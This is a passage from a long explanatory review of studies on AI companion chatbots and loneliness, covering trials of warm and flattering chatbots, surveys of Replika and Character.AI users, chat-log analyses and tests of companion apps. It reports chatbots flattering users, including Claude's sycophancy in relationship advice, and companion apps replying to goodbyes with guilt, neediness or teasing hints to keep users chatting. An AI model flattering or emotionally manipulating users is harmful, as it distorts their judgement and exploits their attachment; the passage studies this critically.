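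The chosen-use column can't show that long conversations made anyone lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative, that lonely people just talk more, but events during the month could still explain the link. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer, and the loneliness caused by the break-up would then look like an effect of the chatbot.

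Even the voice comparison doesn't rely purely on random assignment, because the analysis removes the effect of time spent talking. People given a voice chatbot talked to it for longer, 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. In real life, using voice would also bring any effects of that extra time, so the overall effect of voice could be smaller than the table suggests.

All of these effects are tiny. Loneliness was measured on a scale of 1 to 4, and a shift of 0.04 would be too small to notice in any one person. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier (by 0.03) than people who chose their own topics, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

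Over the four weeks, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both. The trial also tested ChatGPT with its usual safeguards, and more than 70 percent of the participants had never used a companion app.

### Warmth

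Kirk and colleagues ran a trial in Britain that comes closer to isolating what makes a chatbot a companion. They took one open model, Llama 3.1, and found the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which meant joking, claiming feelings, confiding, and showing an investment in the user. They then added or subtracted this direction, called a steering vector, in measured amounts to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm.

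A sample of 2,028 adults chosen to match the British population were randomly assigned to one version of the chatbot and talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to talk about either emotional matters or politics, and to a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier chats.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The gap narrowed as people grew tired of the warm chatbots and got used to the cold ones. Warm chatbots also improved people's mood slightly, by 2.5 points per conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

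Attachment, however, increased. Users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and this sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. So people wanted the chatbot more while enjoying it less, a pattern also seen in addiction research. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23 percent of participants, and estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For warm chatbots used for emotional conversations, roughly what a companion app offers, they estimate one extra case for every 11 people.

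The researchers sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over four weeks, which falls well short of diagnosing dependence. Much of the growing sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness at the end of a month of daily conversations does not amount to a disorder.

The health results are the most reliable part of the trial. After four weeks, warmth had made no difference to emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing), and the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Warmth also had no detectable effect on social health, which covers loneliness and contact with others. People who had talked about their feelings all month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had talked about politics.

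The difference between the two groups may reflect a missed benefit rather than harm. The researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people who had spoken to the chatbot only once. Those who had discussed politics for a month ended up a little better off than the one-time users, and those who had discussed their feelings ended up about the same. People weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, so this comparison is only suggestive.

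The trial shows that making a chatbot warmer does little for users' mental health over a month. It doesn't show how a month of using any chatbot compares with using none. Users became most attached to a moderately warm version, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment, so ordinary assistants may not be far from it.

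### Flattery

Bárbara Ayub's argument was mainly about flattery, which is a separate factor. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of the same model, or to use no AI. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks.

By the end, the flattered group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. Flattery lowered their satisfaction but did not change how much time they spent with other people.

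The details fit the idea that people become less satisfied with human company because they compare it with the AI. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the flattered group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 40 percent of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take more effort. An effect that appears after one conversation is very unlikely to be a loss of social skill, though such a loss could still develop more slowly.

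The effect may be smaller in everyday use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, because flattery should matter most there. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The group without AI filled in no weekly surveys, so the trial can't show whether the flattered users were less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot.

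In the experiment, people with weak social networks did not react more strongly than others on any of the main outcomes, although the inequality argument implies that they would. But three weeks is a short time for a gap between connected and isolated people to develop.

A less flattering companion might also have trouble attracting users. When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 55 percent chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They did not think its advice was more useful.

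### Giving up AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues took AI assistants away from people, whereas all of the trials above gave people a chatbot. Their 625 participants were Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to two weeks without AI assistants and 319 to one day without them, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. One of the researchers, Robert Kraut, had led the 1998 study of new internet users.

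Loneliness fell more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). β is the difference between the groups in how much loneliness changed, in standard deviations of the starting scores, so it would be one point on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 10 points. An effect of this size would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness.

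The p-value means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100 if giving up AI had no effect. That is reasonable evidence of some effect but a poor measure of its size. The published figures imply that the effect is between about 0.01, almost zero, and 0.19. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.3 or more.

The difference was still there two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The estimate was larger (β = −0.16, p = 0.02), but its range was also wide, at roughly 0.03 to 0.30 in size, so there is no good reason to think the effect had grown. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference.

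The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. The increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant on average (p = 0.08), but the gap between the groups widened over time. The two-week group's working hours, mood and general wellbeing didn't change.

About 8 percent of the comments from the two-week group described asking people for help that they would otherwise have gotten from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Other participants said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. But 42 percent reported little or no change in their social lives.

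Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for two weeks may want to feel that it did them good. In the one-day group, 26 percent dropped out before the end, compared with 14 percent in the two-week group, and about a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used AI at some point during that time. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the missing answers, but no adjustment can remove the effect of participants' expectations.

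Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84 percent of the participants, and only 3 percent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment is good evidence that asking ChatGPT for practical help, such as a recipe, can replace a conversation with a family member. A Replika user who stops using the app loses a companion as well as practical help, and losing the companion could make them lonelier.

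People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping, but people who used it for more minutes a day did not benefit more, so the result does not support a simple rule that more use does more harm.

### Relief after minutes, harm over weeks

The short and long experiments can both be right because they make different comparisons. The short ones compare the same person before and after a chat, while the longer ones compare a month that included the chats with a month spent some other way. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction. Her co-author Dunigan Folk described the downside as a trade-off, in which someone talks to an AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". During the week with Jessie, the relief returned with every session and had mostly worn off by the next, which shows how both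 results can hold.

But the evidence for harm over weeks is weaker than the evidence for relief. People given a companion did not end up lonelier than people given another activity in any of these trials. The harmful effects were all small, and came from flattery, emotional conversations as opposed to political ones, and everyday use of an assistant.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and almost everyone else averaged far less. A rough estimate based on Sensor Tower's hours puts companion app users at 44 minutes a day.

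No experiment has yet randomly assigned half of a group of heavy companion app users to stop. The month-long break suggested earlier as a test of displacement would be a useful first step, but two or even four weeks might mostly measure how much people miss the companion. Six months would give them time to get over the loss and perhaps find other company. To detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, researchers would need around 1,600 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for each person's initial loneliness.

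A trial that asked people to stop using AI companions would be hard to run. The most attached users would be especially reluctant to stop, and losing a companion could be dangerous for someone who relies on it in a crisis. Researchers could instead reduce people's time gradually, or let them keep the companion but change how it behaves, for instance by making it flatter them less or encourage them to see friends. App companies could easily make such changes because they already control how the characters talk.

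## Studies that measure companion users' wellbeing

Most people in the trials talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to. Surveys of existing users reach people who chose a companion themselves and have talked to it for months or years. But survey respondents weren't randomly assigned to use a chatbot, so they may have differed from other people before they started.

### How lonely users can make an app look harmful

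Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. A companion app appeals more to lonely people, so 60 of them install it, along with 40 of the other 800. If the app had no effect on loneliness, 60 percent of users would be lonely, compared with 16 percent of non-users (140 out of 900). Even if the app stopped ten users from being lonely, half of the users would still be lonely, about three times the share among non-users.

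Reverse causation can occur when loneliness leads to chatbot use but the result looks as if chatbot use led to loneliness. Some researchers deliberately study how loneliness leads to chatbot use. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* treats depression as leading to loneliness, which then leads to companion use.

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month, about three quarters of them in the United States. On a standard questionnaire, 90 percent counted as lonely and 43 percent as severely or very severely lonely. A separate survey had put loneliness among US college students at 53 percent. But 90 percent of the Replika users also felt they had a medium or high level of support from other people.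 The researchers could not tell whether loneliness had drawn the students to the app.

In answers to open questions, half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion, because it was always available, didn't judge them or was good to talk to. Eighteen percent described something like therapy, and 24 percent described changes in how they thought or behaved, such as coping better with stress in a relationship. Thirty-seven percent reported no benefit.

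Thirty students, or 3 percent, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other 976, 23 percent said that Replika had increased their contact with people, 8 percent said that it had displaced that contact, and the rest didn't mention either.

These are serious benefits, and an average across all users could easily hide them. But the students are judging for themselves that the app caused them, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The sample also favours good experiences, because students whom Replika made miserable might well have deleted it within the first month. The survey is good evidence that some people credit a companion with helping them, but it doesn't reliably show how often companions help or harm.

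The survey also dates from late 2021. At that time, Replika combined AI-generated replies with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it referred users to a crisis line if they used words associated with suicide. The students' reports may not apply to companion apps that lack those features.

### Confiding in a companion

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares users with one another, which avoids the question of how they differ from non-users. The paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, is the source of the Stanford finding about confiding mentioned earlier. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three characters. They measured wellbeing with six questions, which covered life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness,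 support and belonging.

It was difficult to tell which of these people used the app for companionship, and the researchers measured this in three ways. When users had to choose one main purpose, only 12 percent picked companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with their characters. Of the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93 percent had at least one conversation that an AI model classed as companionship.

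Among people who used the app equally intensively, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing on all three measures. The gap was largest for those who named companionship as their main purpose (−0.48), about the same as the gap between single people and people in a relationship in the same analysis (−0.47).

More intensive use in general was associated with higher wellbeing, which seems to contradict this. However, the intensity score combined time spent and the number of characters with answers to questions about how attached people felt to chatbots and how much chatbots were part of their routine. Cheerful people may answer such questions more enthusiastically. The analysis that used chat histories to identify companionship showed no clear link between intensity and wellbeing.

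Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness in their survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The factors they linked to loneliness included neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), the size of people's social networks and problematic use.

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result is that, among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, those more willing to tell a chatbot personal things (self-disclosure) had lower wellbeing, with a coefficient of about −0.30. Among everyone else, self-disclosure was associated with slightly higher wellbeing (+0.08).

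The result depends heavily on how the researchers identified companionship. Only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead used people's descriptions of their relationships, the companionship group grew to more than 570 people, and the difference between the two groups shrank by more than two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

Reverse causation could also explain the result, because people who are already distressed have more to confide. Of the most revealing conversations, 61 percent involved emotional distress and 18 percent suicidal thoughts. Someone who tells a character about suicidal thoughts was probably unhappy beforehand. The study surveyed each person only once, so it can't distinguish this explanation from harm caused by the app.

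One objection is that confiding in people usually goes with better wellbeing, even though distressed people confide in friends too. Stanford University (2026), in its account of the research, calls the finding especially striking for that reason. But the contrast could appear even if talking to a chatbot did no harm, because people who confide in friends must have friends, which is good for wellbeing in itself, while anyone with an app can confide in a character.

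In the paper's figures, intense chatbot use went with higher wellbeing, and the link was stronger among people with smaller social networks. The coefficients imply an association of about 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average and 0.14 for someone whose network is one standard deviation larger. These figures don't support another claim in the university's account, that intense use went with poor wellbeing among people with smaller networks.

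Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The same coefficient could equally mean that a chatbot adds more to the life of someone with fewer friends.

The link between companionship use and low wellbeing was not significantly stronger among people with few social ties (interaction 0.07, p = 0.51). The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference could exist. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, and they confided in it more.

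### Which comes first

Longitudinal studies can provide better evidence because they record how lonely people were before their use changed. The largest, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), covered 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia. Participants could answer four surveys over twelve months. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking companionship. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent of respondents reported using chatbots socially.

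Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers examine separately whether chatbot use precedes loneliness and whether loneliness precedes use. If two people are equally lonely in January, but the one who talks to a chatbot more is the lonelier of the two in May, the difference in use came before the difference in loneliness. If two people use chatbots equally in January, but the lonelier one uses them more in May, the difference in loneliness came first. Both patterns can occur, in which case use and loneliness may each increase the other.

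In the invented town, this method would avoid the false alarm, because researchers would compare the 60 lonely users with the 140 lonely non-users and find the two groups equally lonely months later.

Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and that increased use predicted greater isolation at the next survey. On a broader measure of how socially connected people felt, lower scores also predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower scores.

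Dunn explains the difference in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, saying she would not expect chatbots to reshape people's whole self-image. Social connection is a fairly stable trait, so a few months of chatbot use might change how isolated people feel without changing how connected they believe they are.

Measurement error could also explain the apparent harm. Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, and people who give the same answer can differ a lot. Suppose that 50 of the 200 lonely people in the town are much lonelier than the other 150 but give the same answer in January. Those 50 are more likely to install the app and more likely to be lonely in May. Users would then seem to fare worse than non-users who gave the same answer in January, even if the app had done nothing. A broader and more stable measure should reduce this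 error, and with that measure the apparent harm was no longer significant.

Some other change between surveys could also affect both loneliness and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn asked about major events, including moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent. None was followed by more chatbot use, so these events are an unlikely explanation. Slowly worsening depression would be harder to rule out, because a person might turn to a chatbot early on and become more isolated later.

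The researchers urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Researchers who do not commit to a single test in advance have more opportunities to find a pattern that arose by chance. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is better supported than the finding that chatbots make them lonelier, because it appeared with both measures.

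*Living with AI Companions*, a follow-up of Character.AI users, gives weaker evidence of harm than its subtitle suggests by stating that sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being". The Stanford group surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people had used the app at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later (β = −0.03, p = 0.51), and neither did companionship use or confiding.

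The significant link was indirect. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, when intensive use went with lower wellbeing. This indirect link was also only −0.03. Together, the two figures imply that someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.06 standard deviations below average on wellbeing a year later, which is a very small difference.

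The second step of the indirect link has the original problem again, because it compares use and wellbeing in the same survey. A man who became depressed during the year might talk to his characters more as a result, and the figures would look the same as if the extra use had made him depressed. The analysis adjusts for wellbeing a year earlier, but it can't show whether use or wellbeing changed first during that year.

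The same problem affects the study's evidence for displacement. People who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This pattern fits displacement, but the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't show that anyone's social life had shrunk. The study also should not count as independent confirmation, because its sample probably overlaps with the earlier Stanford one. Both studies recruited by the same criteria over partly the same period.

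In the follow-up, people who had used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship and to confide in it, even after the analysis adjusted for how much they already did so. Someone who starts with long fantasy adventures may therefore come to rely on a character for company, which a survey of why people installed the app would miss.

### Less loneliness but more social anxiety

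A study of Chinese students linked AI chatbots to both benefit and harm. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students at four colleges three times in one term, about eight weeks apart. The students used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Doubao and DeepSeek for an average of 38 minutes a day. Hu asked how supported the students felt when using the chatbots, which is different from how much they used them.

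Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. A one standard deviation increase in support was associated with a loneliness score 0.9 points lower, on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the link was much weaker and not statistically significant.

More support from chatbots also predicted more anxiety about social interaction in both periods. One standard deviation more support in the second survey was associated with a score about two points higher on a 0-to-80 anxiety scale in the third. Anxious students in turn became lonelier, though this indirect effect of chatbot support on loneliness was small.

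Psychologists would expect the link with anxiety if chatbots deprived people of practice with other people. But Hu did not measure how often the students met other people, and students who were becoming more anxious may have valued a chatbot's support more. Practice with AI can also encourage people to talk to each other. In an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

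The reduction in loneliness depended on the students' human relationships. More support from chatbots clearly predicted less loneliness in the third survey among students who felt well supported by family and friends at the start (−0.29), but the link was close to zero among those with little human support (−0.02). Hu stresses that this second group was not harmed.

Hu's method is less able to rule out reverse causation than one might expect from three surveys, because it mixes changes within each student with lasting differences between students. For example, some people may feel supported by everything around them, including chatbots, and also be less prone to loneliness. Hu tried a model that separates the changes from the lasting differences, but it did not produce a stable result.

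The data also have problems. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which students were in which class. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so the results are less certain than the published p-values imply. The paper also reports that 55 percent of students in the second survey reached the threshold for at least moderate depression, but the average and spread of the scores would put the share closer to three quarters. This inconsistency doesn't directly affect the main result, but it is a reason to wait for another study before relying on that result.

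Besides its interviews, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* analysed social media posts, which can track people without questionnaires. It found that users of AI companions expressed more grief, focused more on relationships, and wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Expressing grief may be healthy, but the increase in talk of suicide is alarming. However, this method measures only what people write about, and someone who joins a forum for companion users may mention loneliness more often because other members do.

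### Who is most at risk

The most consistent finding in these studies is that people who seek company from a chatbot tend to be lonelier or more isolated. Folk and Dunn found that feeling isolated came before increased use, and Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close ties were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship. The Replika students were unusually lonely, although most felt supported. Companion apps therefore probably attract many people who were already at risk of poor mental health.

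Three surveys compared the link between companion app use and wellbeing in more and less vulnerable groups, and their results differed. It is therefore unclear whether the apps harm vulnerable people more than others.

| Study | More vulnerable group | Result in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adults with few close friends and relatives | Companionship use went with lower wellbeing, but no more strongly than in other users |
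| Hu | Students with little human support | Support from chatbots had no clear link with later loneliness |
| Japanese survey cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* | Very lonely adults | Companion use had its strongest link with higher wellbeing |

None of these results shows that companions do more harm to isolated people. Hu's results support part of the inequality argument, because the better-connected students gained more, while the Japanese survey of lonely adults suggests the opposite. The results may differ because of age, culture or the kind of chatbot, or because isolated people who got nothing from a companion stopped using it before researchers could survey them.

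How people use a companion may be a better warning sign than how few friends they have. In the Stanford survey, wellbeing was lowest among people who went to Character.AI mainly for company and also used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Liu and colleagues identified problematic use, but not the amount of use, as a factor in loneliness. These patterns could help a doctor or a parent recognise someone who needs support, even if the chatbot did not cause the problem.

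Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and that these people may be more vulnerable to further isolation. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but don't replace better food. Her comparison is consistent with both the Replika students' accounts and the findings about later isolation.

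## Chat records, tests of the apps, and court cases

Chat records are more direct evidence than questionnaires, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published analyses of their users' conversations, but these show how people seek company from the assistants ChatGPT and Claude, not from the apps whose hours Sensor Tower counted. For companion apps, some of the most direct evidence comes from researchers who tested the apps and from lawsuits.

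### How much of the talk is emotional

The Harvard Business Review article that La Nación cited put therapy and companionship at the top of its 2025 ranking of uses for generative AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that such uses were rare. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of the classified messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 percent, according to a summary by the United Nations University (UNU).

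Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed identifying details, and a language model sorted each message into one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No one on the research team saw the messages, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard. The magazine's ranking instead used what people wrote about AI on public forums such as Reddit and Quora.

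*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Posts about programming became less common, perhaps because that use had become routine. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment began to rise in May 2024, just after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. People don't post about everything they use ChatGPT for, and someone who talked to it throughout a divorce may be more likely to post about it than someone who asks it for a recipe every evening.

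Even on that forum, only about 3.5 percent of posts were about therapy (2,253 posts) or companionship (2,926 posts), with 364 counted in both. If a list divides AI use into a hundred narrow purposes, the top one can account for only a few percent of the total.

The 1.9 percent figure is better evidence of how people use ChatGPT, but it is a share of messages, not of users. It is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 20 percent of chatbot users turn to chatbots for emotional support or advice. If those users send as many messages as everyone else, and a tenth of their messages are about their feelings, emotional messages would make up 2 percent of the total.

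The 1.9 percent figure probably also misses some emotional use, because each message could have only one topic. A request for help with a text to an ex-boyfriend might count as writing, and a question about panic attacks as health. OpenAI classed 11 percent of use as "expressing", a looser category for messages that neither ask for information nor request a piece of work. Even 1.9 percent of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million messages a day.

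Records of Claude conversations show similar results. Anthropic estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations were emotional, a category that included advice and companionship, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured a different category, people asking what they should do in their own lives, and found that it made up 6 percent of conversations. Most of those conversations were about health, careers or money. Only 12 percent of them, or 0.7 percent of all conversations, were about relationships.

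### Who the emotional users are

The 2 percent average may reflect a few people who confide in ChatGPT constantly, rather than nearly everyone doing so occasionally. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this pattern. The study, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, accompanied the four-week trial described earlier.

The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day. Automatic classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for 25 signs of emotional use, such as expressions of loneliness or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Among the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, often in less than 1 percent of their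 conversations. The signs appeared regularly among the top tenth of these users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

That top tenth comes from an already extreme group, so it doesn't show how many ChatGPT users are emotionally involved. Most of the heaviest voice users rarely showed these signs, so heavy use and emotional use are different things. This distinction may also hold for companion apps, but people choose those apps for a relationship, so their records could look very different.

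OpenAI also received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of each group did. Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared on ChatGPT's website, so it missed people who never used the site.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users over three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, emotional signs declined or stayed level for most and increased for a small group. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually leads to attachment. The researchers had no information about users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether the increases came from the chatbot's behaviour or from something like a bereavement.

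A use that takes up few messages can still matter a great deal to the people involved. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained on the Reddit forum. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 posts in about a week that expressed frustration with the new version, objected to losing the old one or reported missing conversations. At least 406 of them, or 30 percent, involved emotional support or attachment. People who are upset are more likely to post, so the 30 percent, like the magazine's ranking, is not a reliable measure of use. But the posts show that a routine product update can feel like a loss to some users.

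### Flattery in real conversations

Chat records can also show how often chatbots flatter people outside an experiment. Anthropic had an AI model grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, looking for sycophancy such as agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only one side. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of all the conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships.

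Claude was sycophantic about relationships partly because users often challenged its answers. They did so in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other areas, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged. Anthropic then trained later models on invented relationship conversations based on these patterns. In a test on difficult cases, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though other changes to the model may have contributed.

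Anthropic measured these rates in its own product, using another version of Claude as the grader. Ibrahim and colleagues gave one group in the flattery experiment a chatbot that flattered them throughout. Anthropic's figures suggest that someone asking Claude about a relationship would get a sycophantic answer only some of the time, so the effect on their satisfaction with other people might be smaller than in the experiment. Companion apps could be more or less sycophantic than Claude.

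In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found that people usually sounded more positive as an emotional conversation went on. That fits the relief people reported after 15 minutes in the experiments. But a transcript ends when the user leaves, so it can't show how they felt the next morning.

### How companion apps hold attention

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five companion apps in November 2025: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They chose popular apps that focus on relationships with highly customisable characters, which left out Character.AI and PolyBuzz. One researcher followed a script for signing up to each app, trying the free features, subscribing and cancelling. Two researchers then independently annotated recordings of the later stages.

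They recorded 276 "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company and disadvantage the user. Many were ordinary sales tricks, such as a large subscribe button beside a tiny cross to decline. The counts don't measure harm, and annotators have more to find in an app with more screens. Companion apps differ from other apps in how they combine these tricks with a simulated relationship.

Users can customise a character's looks, age, personality and past. Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, much like a dating profile. Replika puts its character in a room the user can decorate, and the character keeps a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away. These features may make the fiction more enjoyable, but they also give users more to buy and more to lose if they leave.

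According to their app-store descriptions, Replika can improve mental wellbeing and Nomi can deepen relationships. The three-week trial of Replika found no significant change in loneliness or social health. Rauh and colleagues did not test whether the apps have these benefits, but they did find misleading claims about what the characters could do, including "infinite" memory.

Other features reward people for coming back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and show the "relationship" as a level that rises with use. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications. Once notifications were on, Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive.

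Some apps also sell upgrades during conversations. In the Indiana Daily Student's *The AI apps selling love, sex and digital soulmates*, a 50-year-old man called Anthony describes flirting with his new Replika girlfriend for an hour on a train. The chatbot sent photos that he could see only if he upgraded, so he bought a $70 annual subscription. He says his feelings later grew into love, and he still hopes to find a human partner.

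### What happens when users say goodbye

An app's response to a goodbye is a good test of whether it puts its users' wishes first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied these responses in six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbyes from each app and judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something.

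| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37 percent leaves out Flourish, the wellbeing app from the six-week student trial, and falls to 31 percent when Flourish is included. An AI wrote the conversations and the researchers supplied the parting lines, although the paper's abstract describes the goodbyes as "real". Real users might get different replies, especially after months with the same character.

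Companies may not have planned these messages. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users may want a jealous or clingy character. Language models are also trained on a great deal of romantic fiction. But Flourish shows that an app can avoid such replies, and a company that allows them benefits from any extra time users spend on its app as a result.

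De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Says the character needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
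| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint kept people chatting by making them curious, while some of the other replies annoyed them. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening.

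In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so an app doesn't need a long relationship with someone to delay their exit. In a third, people who read the possessive or needy replies were much more likely to say they would stop using the app than those who read a neutral one. The hint did not have this effect. Because the most effective tactic was also the least likely to drive users away, competition between apps may not remove it.

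Manipulative replies to goodbyes can't explain much of the time people spend on companion apps, though. If a quarter of conversations included a goodbye, 37 percent of the replies were manipulative and each manipulative reply added 80 seconds, roughly the largest effect in the experiment, the average conversation would be about seven seconds longer. A quarter is a generous guess, since the researchers found goodbyes in 23 percent of conversations on an older chatbot and about 12 percent on Flourish. The share was higher in long conversations, sometimes more than half, but even then the average gain would be about 15 seconds.

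Notifications, daily rewards and relationship levels might add much more time, because they affect whether someone opens the app. Neither study measured that effect. The total hours therefore include both time people wanted to spend and time the design led them to spend, in unknown proportions. A company could separate the two by switching off these features for a random half of its users. If those users spent far less time on the app and didn't miss the extra time, much of it would have been due to the design and not their preferences.

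### Two deaths and what the lawsuits allege

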